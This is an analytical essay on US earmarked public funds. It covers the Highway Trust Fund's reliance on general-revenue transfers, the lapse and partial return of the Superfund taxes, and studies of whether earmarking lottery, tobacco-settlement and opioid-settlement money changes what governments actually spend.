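Every five or six years Congress passes a law that gives the fund's programmes contract authority, which is permission to sign binding commitments before the cash is available. A state then builds a road, at first largely with its own money, and bills the federal government for a fixed share of the cost, usually at least 80 per cent. According to Davis and Higgins, about 25 cents of each new dollar for highways leaves the Treasury in the first year, compared with 10 cents for public transport. Much of the cost of a five-year law therefore falls due after the law expires.

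For the last or peak year of each law, the table compares the new commitments Congress allowed with the fund's income.

| Law | Year | New commitments ($ billion) | Taxes and interest ($ billion) | Commitments as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 act | 1997 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 97% |
| 1998 act | 2002 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 126% |
| 2005 act | 2009 | 52.2 | 35.0 | 149% |
| 2012 act | 2014 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 130% |
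| 2015 act | 2020 | 58.7 | 42.7 | 137% |
| 2021 act | 2026 | 80.0 | 47.2 | 169% |

Spending began to exceed receipts under the 1998 act, which was supposed to tie the two together. When Congress passed the act's successor in 2005, it expected the fund's balance and a growing economy to cover the difference until 2009, but the money ran out in 2008.

By then Congress couldn't solve the problem by cutting new commitments, because most of the bills were for old ones. It also couldn't easily refuse to pay them. Unlike Ephram Nestor, who had no property right in a Social Security pension, a state that has finished approved work has an enforceable claim. States have sued over late payment and won, and the general fund covers such judgments if necessary. So even without a special transfer, general taxpayers would have paid at least some of the bills.

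### Did transit and environmental programmes cause the gap?

Some critics blame the fund's spending on things other than roads. Congress created it to build roads, but since 1983 the fund has also had a separate account for public transport. Later laws added programmes for air quality, cycling and walking, and lower carbon emissions. The fund also pays for electric vehicle charging points.

The transit account began in 1982, when Congress voted to raise the gasoline tax from 4 cents to 9 and reserved one of the five new cents for transit. Defenders of the change say it won the votes that sustained the fund, because members from big cities had little reason to support a higher fuel tax that paid only for roads. The timing is consistent with that claim, since Congress hadn't raised the tax since 1959 and then, with transit included, raised it three times between 1982 and 1993. But the roads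 built in the 1950s and 1960s were wearing out by 1982, so Congress might have acted anyway, and the same coalition hasn't managed an increase since 1993.

Better evidence that transit's supporters can protect the spending comes from 2026, when the Transportation Department suggested abolishing the transit account. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026), in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, report that Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from mostly rural West Virginia who chairs the Senate's highway committee, signalled that the idea had no chance in Congress.

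In the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for fiscal 2026, transit accounts for about a fifth of the trust fund's spending but about a third of its shortfall. The forecast has the transit account spending $16.9 billion and receiving $5.7 billion in taxes, while the highway account spends $62.2 billion and receives $41.6 billion.

Davis tested whether the fund would balance if it went back to paying only for roads. The test excluded transit, vehicle safety, truck safety and every highway programme that wasn't "traditional" concrete, asphalt and steel. New commitments for 2026 would still have exceeded that year's user taxes by about $9.5 billion.

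That number is now too high, because Davis used a forecast that the gasoline tax would raise $24.7 billion in 2026, and the budget office has since raised its forecast to $28.2 billion. If nothing else changed, the gap would be about $6 billion. The conclusion still holds, and the budget office's cash figures also support it. Even if the highway account received all of the fund's taxes in 2026, including transit's share, it would spend about $15 billion more than it took in, although that figure includes the non-traditional highway programmes.

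Davis suggests that removing transit and trimming a few highway programmes might once have closed the gap. In fiscal 2021, the fund's whole highway programme, extras included, received $47.1 billion in new commitments, while user taxes raised $43.4 billion. By 2026, the highway programme's commitments had grown by about a third, to $63.4 billion. Spending on extras made the fund's problem worse, but it doesn't explain why road-building alone now costs more than road users pay.

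### Transfers from the general fund

Davis and Higgins put the transfers from the general fund since 2008 at $272 billion, while Davis had put them at $275 billion a year earlier. Almost all of the difference is $3.7 billion that Congress moved from a smaller trust fund for cleaning up leaking underground fuel tanks. Kirk and Mallett list that money separately. Drivers had paid it through a tax of 0.1 cent a gallon, so the lower figure is a fairer measure of how much the highway fund has relied on general revenue. The 2021 infrastructure law provided the largest transfer by far, $118 billion.

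Congress could have raised the fuel tax instead. Davis and Higgins estimate that the fund would need an extra 10 cents a gallon immediately, rising to 17.8 cents by 2036. The average light vehicle uses 492 gallons a year, so the increase would cost its owner about $49 a year at first and $88 by 2036. To balance the fund through cuts alone, Congress would have to reduce new commitments for both highways and transit by 48 per cent immediately.

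Congress finds it easier to agree on a transfer from general revenue than on raising taxes or cutting spending, and the same would probably be true for Social Security. Transfers also avoid an old dispute between states. When the fund relied on its own taxes, some states paid in more than they got back and complained about it. General revenue now adds so much that every state gets back more than its drivers pay in. If Congress balanced the fund again, some states would probably become net payers again.

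From 2012 to 2015, Congress tried to offset the transfers with savings or new income elsewhere. Paul Ryan, who chaired the House Budget Committee and later became speaker, insisted on this, and most of the transfers were offset, at least on paper. But the 2012 law offset $8.7 billion of its transfer with "pension smoothing", which saves the government money for ten years and then costs it more than it saved. Congress didn't try to offset the transfers it made in 2020 and 2021, so they add to the deficit.

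The transfers also make the fund look healthier than it is, because the $118 billion had earned nearly $20 billion in interest by 2026. The Eno Center for Transportation's *HTF Ran $30.6 Billion User-Pay Deficit in FY 2025* leaves this interest out, on the grounds that the government shouldn't get credit for paying itself interest on money it just gave itself. In fiscal 2025, user taxes of $44.2 billion covered 59 per cent of the fund's spending. Early that year, Davis expected this share to fall to 43 per cent by 2035, but the budget office's June 2026 figures imply about 58 per cent, mainly because the office now expects much more gasoline-tax revenue.

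Since general taxpayers supply so much of the money, Congress could abolish the fund and pay for roads directly from general revenue. Supporters want to keep the fund because its contract authority lets states plan several years ahead without waiting for Congress to approve the money each year. Tomer (2025), in *How to reform the Highway Trust Fund for greater impact*, defended it on these grounds at the hearing where Davis testified. Critics reply that highways were given this privilege because their users paid for them. Schools and defence have to compete for general revenue every year, and it isn't obvious why roads should be exempt once they depend on it too.

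### The 2026 reauthorisation

The 2021 law authorised the highway and transit programmes until 30 September 2026. In May the House transportation committee approved a five-year successor, the BUILD America 250 Act. The bill would authorise $580 billion from the trust fund and the general fund combined, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). It would also introduce a yearly registration fee for electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids.

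The bill didn't say where most of the missing money would come from. The transportation committee can promise the spending, but the Ways and Means Committee controls the fund's taxes and hadn't acted on the bill by July. The Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Says House Surface Bill Needs $150B GF Transfer Through 2031* (2026) calculates the missing amount from Congressional Budget Office estimates. At existing levels of spending, adjusted for inflation, the fund would be $131.2 billion short by September 2031. The bill would add $16.4 billion of spending, and the new vehicle fees would bring in only $3.8 billion by then. The fund also needs about $5 billion in hand to pay its bills on time. In total, the fund would need $148.9 billion, which would raise the transfers since 2008 to about $420 billion.

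The full House didn't vote on the bill before the deadline. Instead, Congress extended the existing programmes until 11 December in a short-term law to keep the whole government running. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov’t Funding* (2026). Such delays are normal, and the Congressional Research Service reports that each of the five highway laws before the 2021 one, going back to 1991, also expired before Congress had agreed on a replacement. The fuel taxes continued because they run on a separate timetable.

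The extension did leave out a large part of transport funding. The 2021 law had also guaranteed transport programmes about $37 billion a year for five years, paid directly from the general fund rather than through the trust fund. That guarantee ended on 30 September. Programmes paid from the trust fund continued at their 2026 levels, but some that relied on the direct money, including one for repairing bridges, got no new funding. Wood (2026) reports in *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* that on 2 December transport groups and Democratic legislators were still asking Congress to restore the guaranteed funding, in a further extension and eventually in a long-term law.

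A long-term law will probably have to wait for the next Congress. Democrats take control of the House in January, and their likely committee chair, Rick Larsen, wants to start from the same bill, which he wrote with the Republicans. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Steve Davis, 2026), from an advocacy group that wants more spent on transit and repairs, argues that doing so would preserve a system that is already bankrupt. Even a one-year extension would need about $4 billion for the transit account, which the Eno Center for Transportation expects to run out of money in late summer 2027. The highway account would follow in fiscal 2028.

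Congress will probably make another transfer, since it has done so every time the fund has run short since 2008. But Davis and Higgins doubt it can do this indefinitely. A new five- or six-year law would expire in the early 2030s, about when Social Security's retirement fund is due to run out, and roads would then have to compete with pensions for general revenue.

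## What happened to Superfund when its taxes lapsed?

Congress let the highway fuel tax lose value but kept renewing it. The taxes that funded Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, expired at the end of 1995, and none returned until 2022. By the end of September 2003 the programme had used up the trust fund's uncommitted money. General tax revenue replaced most of the lost money, but spending on long-term cleanups still fell by more than a third between 1999 and 2007. When two of the taxes came back, Congress cut the programme's ordinary funding, so only about half of the new tax money has added to the programme's total funding.

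### Polluters and the fund

The 1980 law that created Superfund provides two ways to pay for a cleanup. The first is to make the polluter pay, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does where it can. GAO's *Superfund* (2008) explains the liability rules. A company can be liable even if it wasn't careless or dumped the waste before 1980. If the harm can't be divided among the polluters, one company can owe the whole cost. A company that ignores an order may also owe damages of up to three times what EPA spends as a result.

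The trust fund is mainly for sites where EPA can't find the polluter, or where the polluter can't pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues* reports that polluters were cleaning up about 70 per cent of the sites on the National Priorities List, EPA's list of the worst sites, leaving about 30 per cent to the fund. The fund also helps EPA deal with polluters who can pay, because EPA may clean up a site first and recover the cost later. EPA has said that companies settle more readily when they know it has the money to do this.

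Some settlement money goes into special accounts, each tied to a particular site. These accounts held about $3.7 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). More than half of the sites on the list have no such account, so this money does little to help them.

Superfund originally taxed crude oil and certain chemicals, and Congress later added a tax on corporate income. By the 1990s the oil tax was 9.7 cents a barrel, and the corporate tax was 0.12 per cent of income above $2 million a year. From fiscal 1991 to 1995 the corporate tax raised $3.1 billion, the oil tax $2.8 billion and the chemical taxes $1.3 billion. Together these taxes supplied about two-thirds of the programme's revenue.

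### How the fund ran down

The taxes had lapsed once before. In 2007 dollars, receipts fell from $464 million in fiscal 1985 to $25 million in 1986, and the fund had almost nothing in reserve. Congress renewed and enlarged the taxes in 1986, and they raised $1.3 billion the following year.

When the taxes expired again in December 1995, the fund had nearly $4 billion that EPA hadn't yet committed, so the programme could carry on as before. The Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee opposed renewing the taxes unless Congress also removed or loosened the liability rules, and Congress couldn't agree on how to do that. For fiscal 1998, it approved an extra $650 million for Superfund on condition that a reform bill became law by 15 May 1998, but none did. President Clinton asked every year for the taxes to be reinstated, but George W. Bush's administration didn't ask for them.

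Congress also knew it could keep the programme going without the taxes. GAO's *Superfund* (1998) found no legal obstacle to paying for Superfund entirely from general revenue.

The table gives GAO's figures in millions of 2007 dollars. The federal fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 1996 includes the last three months of the taxes. The small receipts in later years came from audits of old tax returns.

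| Fiscal year | Uncommitted balance at start | Dedicated taxes | General fund contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 3,484 | 1,898 | 321 |
| 1996 | 4,602 | 801 | 315 |
| 1997 | 4,739 | 93 | 309 |
| 1998 | 3,270 | 97 | 307 |
| 1999 | 2,600 | 25 | 392 |
| 2000 | 1,773 | 6 | 828 |
| 2001 | 1,459 | 7 | 732 |
| 2002 | 975 | 8 | 767 |
| 2003 | 627 | 0 | 702 |
| 2004 | 0 | 1 | 1,363 |
| 2005 | 0 | 4 | 1,312 |
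| 2006 | 97 | 1 | 1,213 |
| 2007 | 173 | 3 | 1,040 |

When the balance available for new appropriations reached zero, the fund still had cash, but EPA had already committed it to particular work. A year earlier, the fund had $3.4 billion in unspent money, of which only $564 million was free for new appropriations, according to GAO's *Superfund Program* (2003). During fiscal 2003, the Treasury transferred $82.7 million more from the fund to EPA than the fund had available. EPA (2003) concluded that general revenue would have to cover this shortfall and the programme's future needs. In fiscal 2004, the Treasury's general fund was the programme's only source of money, according to GAO's *Superfund Program* (2004).

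Congress could spend less on Superfund without breaking a contract, because people who live near a toxic site have no contract for work that EPA hasn't started. A state that has finished a road, by contrast, is owed money for it.

### Less money or harder sites?

Superfund's annual appropriation stayed between $1.65 billion and $1.85 billion, in 2007 dollars, from 1995 to 1999, while the trust fund's balance lasted. By 2007 the appropriation had fallen to $1.25 billion. Part of the fall was bookkeeping, because Congress had moved some health research and a redevelopment programme into other accounts. EPA's spending on long-term cleanups is a better measure, and it fell by 37 per cent, from $1,119 million in 1999 to $707 million in 2007.

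The shortage clearly delayed new work. GAO's *Superfund* (2015) reports that from 1999 to 2013, about a third of new construction projects at nonfederal sites got no funding in the year they were ready to start. The report leaves out federal sites because federal agencies pay to clean up their own.

A shortage of money, and not just bigger projects, seems to have limited how many projects EPA funded. The economic stimulus law of 2009 gave Superfund an extra $600 million, and EPA funded all 44 projects that were ready in 2009 and 2010. In 2012, after EPA had spent most of the extra money, it funded none of the 21 that were ready, and in 2013 it funded 8 of 30. The sites can't have become much easier to clean up in 2009 and much harder three years later. However, EPA also funded every ready project in 2007, without a stimulus, so the share in any one year depends partly on how many projects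 are waiting. Starts seem to have stayed low. An advocacy group, the Public Interest Network (2021), counted 24 in fiscal 2020, against an average of 54 a year from 1983 to 2019, although the pandemic may have affected that year.

The shortage's effect on the number of sites finished is less clear. A site counts as "construction complete" when the building work is done and the threats are under control, even if it still needs decades of groundwater treatment. Completions fell from 80 in 1999 to 13 in 2013. EPA officials blamed smaller budgets, fewer staff, more complex sites and fewer sites left to finish.

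GAO's figures can be used to estimate the effect of the last of these, the smaller pool of unfinished sites. There were 630 unfinished sites in 1999 and 428 in 2013. If EPA and the polluters had finished the same share of them in 2013 as in 1999, they would have completed about 54. The smaller pool therefore explains roughly 26 of the 67 lost completions, and money, staff and difficulty together explain the rest.

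The difficulty of the sites seems to have mattered a lot. By GAO's yearly totals, which include federal sites, completions fell from about 87 a year in 1997 to 2000 to about 40 a year in 2001 to 2006. The drop came while the fund still had money, and it is too large for the fund's troubles to explain directly. If polluters were paying for 70 per cent of the sites being finished, losing every completion that EPA paid for would have cut the total only to about 61 a year. Mining sites are by far the most expensive to clean up, and the number on the list rose from 10 in 1999 to 44 in 2013.

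Funding did affect how quickly EPA finished individual projects, and a site may include several projects. Project completions rose from 47 in 2010 to 87 in 2012, and EPA officials credited the stimulus. So the lapse probably delayed a good deal of work, but most of the fall in finished sites would probably have happened anyway.

### The taxes return

In 2021 Congress reinstated the chemical taxes from July 2022 through 2031. In 2022 it permanently reinstated the petroleum tax, starting in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it didn't reinstate the corporate tax, which it had repealed in 2014.

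Congress also changed how EPA gets the money. Previously, EPA could spend only what Congress appropriated from the fund each year, however much was in it. Under a December 2022 law, EPA can spend each year's tax receipts the following year without another vote by Congress.

The taxes raised much less than the government first expected. EPA forecast $2.5 billion for fiscal 2024 in its budget request, and in March 2024 the government lowered the estimate to $2.17 billion, according to *Superfund*, a GAO director's testimony to the Senate (Gómez, 2025). The Treasury collected $1.46 billion. The forecast for fiscal 2025 was more accurate, as the Treasury expected $1.59 billion and collected $1.61 billion.

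Meanwhile, Congress cut Superfund's annual appropriation. It had been roughly $1.2 billion for several years before the taxes returned, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), but was down to $537 million by fiscal 2024. For 2026 Congress cut it by another 47 per cent, to $283 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). EPA's main cleanup programme now gets no annual appropriation, and EPA says it intends to "fully replace" that funding with tax receipts.

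| Fiscal year | Annual appropriation ($ million) | Tax receipts available ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the taxes returned | about 1,200 | 0 | about 1,200 |
| 2024 | 537 | 1,440 | 1,977 |
| 2025 | 538 | 1,462 | 2,000 |
| 2026 | 283 | 1,607 | 1,890 |
| 2027 (president's request and Treasury forecast) | 290 | 1,712 | 2,002 |

The restored taxes have added to the programme's money but also replaced some of its earlier funding. In 2025 the programme had about $800 million more than before, or 55 cents for each dollar of tax. In 2026 the gain fell to 43 cents per dollar because Congress had cut the appropriation again. The table leaves out a one-off $3.5 billion that Congress gave Superfund in the 2021 law.

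This calculation assumes that without the taxes Congress would have kept the appropriation at $1.2 billion. That seems reasonable, since the appropriation was already about $1.25 billion in 2004 and Congress hadn't raised it to match inflation. But if Congress would otherwise have raised it 20 per cent by 2026, only 28 cents of each tax dollar was new money.

More money doesn't immediately lead to more cleanup. EPA began fiscal 2026 with $1.21 billion of tax money it hadn't committed to any work, according to OpenOMB's *State and Tribal Assistance Grants and 3 other accounts*, a published record of White House spending approvals. Some of the delay comes from the timetable, since the Treasury didn't certify the 2024 receipts until February 2025 and EPA submitted its plan for spending them that August.

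### Should the taxed industries pay?

Opponents of the taxes complain, correctly, that they fall on careful and careless companies alike. The old tax was 9.7 cents on every barrel, whatever the refinery did with its waste. It therefore gave companies no reason to handle their waste better, although the liability rules did. A company founded in 1990 helped to pay for dumping in the 1960s, and some companies paid twice, first to clean up their own sites and then through the tax.

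Supporters reply that the oil and chemical industries at least profited from the substances EPA is now cleaning up. If these industries don't pay for the abandoned sites, general taxpayers will, and most of them had even less to do with the pollution. Both sides said they supported the "polluter pays" principle, but the Bush administration meant that whoever polluted a site should pay for it, while its critics meant that the industries behind the pollution should pay when nobody else could.

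The supporters have the better argument on the oil and chemical taxes, because someone who didn't cause the pollution has to pay either way. Their argument is weaker on the corporate tax, which a large insurance company would have paid just as a chemical manufacturer did.

### Why the taxes were easy to lose

In 1995 the opponents of the Superfund taxes only had to wait for them to expire, whereas Walpole had needed Parliament's approval to raid the sinking fund, and his opponents could speak against it. If the Superfund taxes had been permanent, Congress would have had to pass a repeal, which Clinton could have vetoed. But a president can't veto a failure to renew, so Clinton could only keep asking Congress to renew them. The fund's large balance made waiting easier, because no cleanup had to stop when the taxes expired.

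Companies also had a clearer stake in the taxes than people living near the sites did. Before the lapse, the oil and chemical taxes cost those two industries about $825 million a year, and each company could work out its own share. An estimated 39 million people lived within three miles of a non-federal site in 2013, but in a typical year EPA spent most of its cleanup money at only about 18 sites. Most people nearby could not know whether a renewed tax would have paid to clean up their site. By contrast, every state receives highway money and would notice at once if it stopped.

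Concentrated payers and scattered beneficiaries don't fully explain why the taxes lapsed. The corporate tax fell on far more companies than the other two taxes and raised the most money, yet it is the only one Congress never reinstated. The chairman's demand was also about liability, which affected many companies outside the taxed industries.

Congress has set up a fairly direct test of how much an expiry date matters, because the chemical taxes end in December 2031 unless it renews them, while the petroleum tax has no expiry date. The Treasury expects the chemical taxes to supply about 44 per cent of the Superfund tax money available in fiscal 2027. If they lapse, EPA will not have the $1.2 billion annual appropriation it had before they returned, unless Congress restores it.

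## Does earmarking money change what a government spends?

When Congress restored two of the Superfund taxes, it cut the programme's ordinary funding, so only about half the new money added to the total. State governments have done much the same with lottery profits they promised to schools. Evans and Zhang (2007) estimated in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* that 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked lottery dollar reaches school districts, compared with about 30 cents when a state doesn't earmark the money. Earmarking therefore probably changes spending, but by much less than voters might expect.

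### A worked example

Suppose a state spends $1 billion a year on schools from its general fund. It starts a lottery and earmarks the entire profit, $100 million a year, for schools. The legislature then cuts general fund spending on schools by $60 million a year. Schools now get $1.04 billion, so the earmark has added $40 million. The other $60 million has in effect paid for whatever the legislature did with the savings, such as building prisons or cutting taxes.

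This is substitution, as with the hotel tax for lead pipes. It is possible because money is fungible, meaning any dollar can replace any other. An audit of the lottery account would again find nothing wrong, because all $100 million goes to schools, as the law requires. An auditor who also checked the ordinary budget still couldn't be sure the lottery caused the cut, because enrolment might have fallen or the state might have been short of money.

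Some states have tried to prevent this by forbidding cuts to the ordinary budget. According to a study reported by Education Week (1987), such rules usually don't work, because inflation pushes spending up every year. If the school budget would have grown to $1.06 billion without the lottery, the legislature can obey the rule by freezing it at $1 billion and spend the other $60 million elsewhere.

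| $ million | General fund | Lottery | Total for schools | Total without the lottery | Added by the earmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature cuts the budget | 940 | 100 | 1,040 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Legislature freezes a budget that would have grown | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,060 | 40 |

A constitutional earmark doesn't solve the problem either. Ohio's constitution has earmarked lottery profits for education since 1987, but the state usually combines them with general revenue to pay for schools, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission (2024). Lottery profits make up about 12 per cent of state spending on schools. Ohio would spend far more than that anyway, so the legislature can obey the constitution and still choose almost any total.

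### Why governments earmark anyway

Buchanan (1963), in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*, treated earmarking as a way for voters to control spending. When a government pays for everything from one general fund, voters have to accept or reject services as a bundle. If each service has its own tax, they can vote for more roads without paying for more of everything else. But this works only if the tax is the service's main source of money. In the lottery example, voters can approve the $100 million but have no direct control over the $1 billion.

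Other economists see earmarking as a way for today's government to restrain later ones. Brett and Keen (2000), in *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes*, use political uncertainty to explain why governments so often tie environmental taxes to particular programmes, when standard economic advice is to keep revenue flexible. Patashnik explained federal trust funds the same way. Marsiliani and Renström (2000), in *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, modelled a similar problem over two periods and found that earmarking only partly solves it.

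Both theories assume that the earmark constrains somebody. Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker (2007), in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, assume that it constrains nobody. In their model, legislators divide the budget to win as much support as possible, and $100 million of lottery profit gives them the same choices whatever its label. The label matters only if it changes what voters reward. Voters might watch the school budget more closely because the state promised the money to schools, which would push school spending up. Or they might see the lottery advertisements, assume that the schools are fine, and stop paying attention, which could leave school spending lower than it would be without the label.

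*Dedicating Tax Revenue* (Crowley and Hoffer, 2012) offers a more cynical theory, that politicians who want a bigger government attach new taxes to popular purposes because voters would reject a general tax increase. If so, these politicians may welcome fungibility, because it lets them spend the money on other things.

### What the lottery studies found

When Evans and Zhang did their study, 38 states had lotteries and 16 of them earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools. They compared these 16 over time with the lottery states that put the profits in the general fund. They could reject the idea that school spending rises dollar for dollar with earmarked profits. They also found that districts spend at least 80 per cent of the lottery money they receive on schools, so schools spend at least 40 to 56 cents of each earmarked dollar.

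Schools get 30 cents of each new dollar even in states that don't earmark, because they are a large part of any state's budget. The effect of the earmark itself is the difference between that figure and the one for states that do earmark, or about 20 to 40 cents per dollar. *Does Earmarking Matter?* (Novarro 2002) similarly found that an earmarked dollar raised school spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar without an earmark.

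Other studies found smaller effects. Dye and McGuire (1992), in *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues On the Level and Composition of Expenditures*, examined how earmarked revenue in general affected states' total spending and their spending on schools, highways and aid to local governments. An extra earmarked dollar either had no effect or raised spending by much less than a dollar. States that relied more heavily on earmarked money for a purpose spent no more on that purpose, and in some cases less.

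Crowley and Hoffer separately examined 15 combinations of tax and purpose, such as sales tax for education, using data from 49 states in 1988, 1993 and 2005. Eight had no statistically significant effect on spending for their purpose, five raised it and two lowered it. An extra dollar of sales tax earmarked for education was associated with 73 cents more spending on other things, which fits their theory that earmarks help governments grow.

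But some of their other estimates are hard to believe. An extra dollar of alcohol tax earmarked for education apparently raised education spending by more than $15. With only 146 observations, the method probably picks up other differences between states. Even the sales-tax result is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. The estimated increase in education spending was 23 cents per earmarked dollar, with a margin of error from about −9 to 56 cents. That range includes zero, but also the lower part of Evans and Zhang's range.

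Pantuosco and colleagues compared six states that earmarked lottery profits for schools with six states, mostly neighbours, that put the profits into their general funds. From 1984 to 2001, growth in lottery revenue significantly affected growth in school spending in four of the general-fund states but in only one of the earmarking states, New Hampshire. They concluded that earmarking has no practical effect on budgets.

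That conclusion is too strong. For the earmarking states together, they estimated that 1 per cent more lottery revenue went with 0.07 per cent more school spending. If lottery profits are about 12 per cent of school spending, as in Ohio now, that is roughly 58 cents of extra school spending per lottery dollar, close to Evans and Zhang's figure. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either zero or a full dollar. Missouri, one of the six states counted as earmarking, put its profits in the general fund until 1994, more than halfway through the period.

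The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Some compare states with and without lotteries, some compare the same state before and after, and others compare lottery states that do and don't earmark. Each must estimate what schools would have received otherwise, and small changes in that estimate can greatly affect the result. A 1986 study cited by Pantuosco and colleagues found that lotteries supplied less than 2 per cent of states' own revenue, so ordinary budget changes can easily hide their effect. Even studies of the same state disagree. Pantuosco and colleagues describe one that found little substitution in Ohio and another that found the lottery hadn't increased education spending there at all.

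States also choose whether to earmark, and the ones that do may differ from the rest. In Pantuosco and colleagues' sample, states that earmarked tended to spend less per pupil. A legislature might promise lottery money to schools because it doesn't plan to give them much else.

Evans and Zhang's range still seems the most useful guide, because they compared earmarking with the realistic alternative and several of the "no effect" findings are too imprecise to contradict them. Dye and McGuire's results are harder to reconcile with that range, but they cover all kinds of earmarked revenue, not just lotteries, which may be unusual because states advertise them so heavily.

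Advertising a lottery as support for education may discourage private donations, though. In *Education's gambling problem*, Jones used donor surveys and charities' tax returns and found that private donations to education fall when a state introduces a lottery to fund it. Donors seem to react to the publicity, since charities didn't cut back their fundraising. Jones also found no evidence of a significant increase in state education spending.

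An earmark can also change who benefits within its purpose, which total spending doesn't show. *Supplement or Supplant?* examined lottery money for universities in all 50 states from 1990 to 2009. According to Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue*, state funding for higher education rose by about 5 per cent from the second year after a state introduced the earmark. Scholarships based on grades also rose, but states cut financial aid for poorer students by about 12 per cent.

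### The tobacco settlement

In 1998 the main cigarette companies settled lawsuits that the states had brought over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay more than $200 billion over the first 25 years, and to keep paying for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. The settlement didn't require the states to spend the money on anything in particular.

Little of it has gone to preventing smoking. In fiscal 2026 the states are receiving $7 billion in settlement payments and spending $728.6 million on prevention and on helping people quit, equal to about 10 per cent of the settlement money, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, recommends spending $3.3 billion. The campaign's *Broken Promises to Our Children*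 gives a lower share, 3.4 per cent, because it counts all tobacco revenue, two-thirds of which comes from taxes that weren't part of the settlement.

The settlement does seem to have led states to spend more on tobacco prevention. Only three states had spent any money on it before 1999, and total state spending reached $749.7 million in fiscal 2002, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. Then state budgets came under pressure, and by fiscal 2004 spending had fallen by 28 per cent. It reached a low of $456.7 million in 2012 and has since recovered to roughly its 2002 level, although the money buys much less because of inflation. California, one of the biggest spenders, increased its spending after voters approved a $2-a-pack tobacco tax in 2016, so the recovery isn't all due to the settlement.

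States have mostly spent their tobacco settlement money on things other than tobacco prevention. Kentucky gives half of its payments to agricultural diversification and splits the rest between early childhood and health care, with nothing specifically for tobacco prevention, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*. Kentucky's legislators chose these earmarks themselves. This isn't a raid, because the settlement never reserved the money for prevention.

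Some states sold bonds that they would repay only from future settlement money, so they got cash up front and investors took the payments as they arrived. Suppose a state expects $100 million a year for 25 years. If investors want 6 per cent interest, it can raise about $1.28 billion immediately. If it uses this to cover two years of budget deficits, it will have no settlement money for the other 23. Wisconsin, New Jersey, New York and California all sold these bonds in 2002 and 2003, mainly to close budget gaps. A later legislature can reverse an ordinary diversion, but it can't take back payments that the state has already sold.

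### The opioid settlements

In the 2020s, companies that made or distributed prescription painkillers settled lawsuits over their part in the addiction crisis. They are expected to pay about $60 billion over nearly two decades. This time the lawyers specified the purpose more carefully. The agreements require most of the money to go to "opioid remediation", meaning efforts to reduce harm from addiction, and list more than 100 suggested uses, according to HealthDay (2026). But the list is broad, and many states have also set aside a share that governments can spend on anything.

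*Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026) reports that state and local governments spent or committed about $3.7 billion in opioid settlement money in 2025. About 9 per cent went to housing, including a $58.6 million programme in Connecticut that gives rental vouchers to people with a verified addiction. For 2024, KFF Health News (2025) counted nearly $2.7 billion, including about $615 million for treatment and $279 million for drugs that reverse overdoses. About a fifth of the money couldn't be traced in public records, so nobody can calculate an exact compliance rate.

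The purchases that get the most attention are fairly small. *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026) lists $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, $130,000 for surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana, at least $84,000 for ordinary city expenses in Mullens, West Virginia, and $36,200 for a pickleball court elsewhere in West Virginia. Together they make up about 0.01 per cent of the 2025 total. There are many more examples, but they don't show where most of the money went. Louisiana's decision to give its sheriffs 20 per cent of the state's money matters more. *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026) found that millions of dollars there went on police equipment and technology instead of treatment.

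Substitution may be a bigger problem than either. Washington, D.C., has for years paid its share of Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, from its general budget. For fiscal 2027 it is moving part of that cost to its opioid settlement money, as Spears and Pattani (2026) report in *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money*. The city's advisory commission on the money has objected. Some of this Medicaid spending may well pay for addiction treatment, but if the city would have paid for it anyway, the settlement adds nothing to treatment and frees money for the rest of the budget. New Brunswick, New Jersey, was unusually open about doing something similar. It spent $520,000 on "homeless services" and told the state that the money was for "budgetary offsets and allocations".

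Other governments have been slow to spend their settlement money. *NM cities slow to spend $110M in opioid settlement funds* (Boyd, 2026) reports that about half of New Mexico's counties and most of its municipalities had spent none of their opioid money by July 2026. The state auditor blamed a shortage of treatment providers and poor coordination, among other things. In Wisconsin, 71 counties and 16 municipalities receive settlement money, and Wisconsin Watch (2026) found that only eight of them had spent more than half of their share. Waiting may be sensible if there is nobody to hire, but it also leaves large balances that governments are tempted to use for other purposes in a bad budget year.

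Enforcement is weak. New York's addiction agency is auditing 19 local governments, but mainly to check whether they have kept and reported proper records. The attorney general's office says other agencies oversee the spending. In February 2026, the state comptroller began a separate audit of the addiction agency's oversight. The attorneys general of Michigan and Kansas have published lists of things the money can't buy. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, has drafted a model law that would require independent audits of anyone receiving more than $1 million, but no state has adopted it. Such audits could stop another pickleball court, but they probably wouldn't detect what Washington is doing, for the same reason that an audit of the lottery account would miss the $60 million cut.

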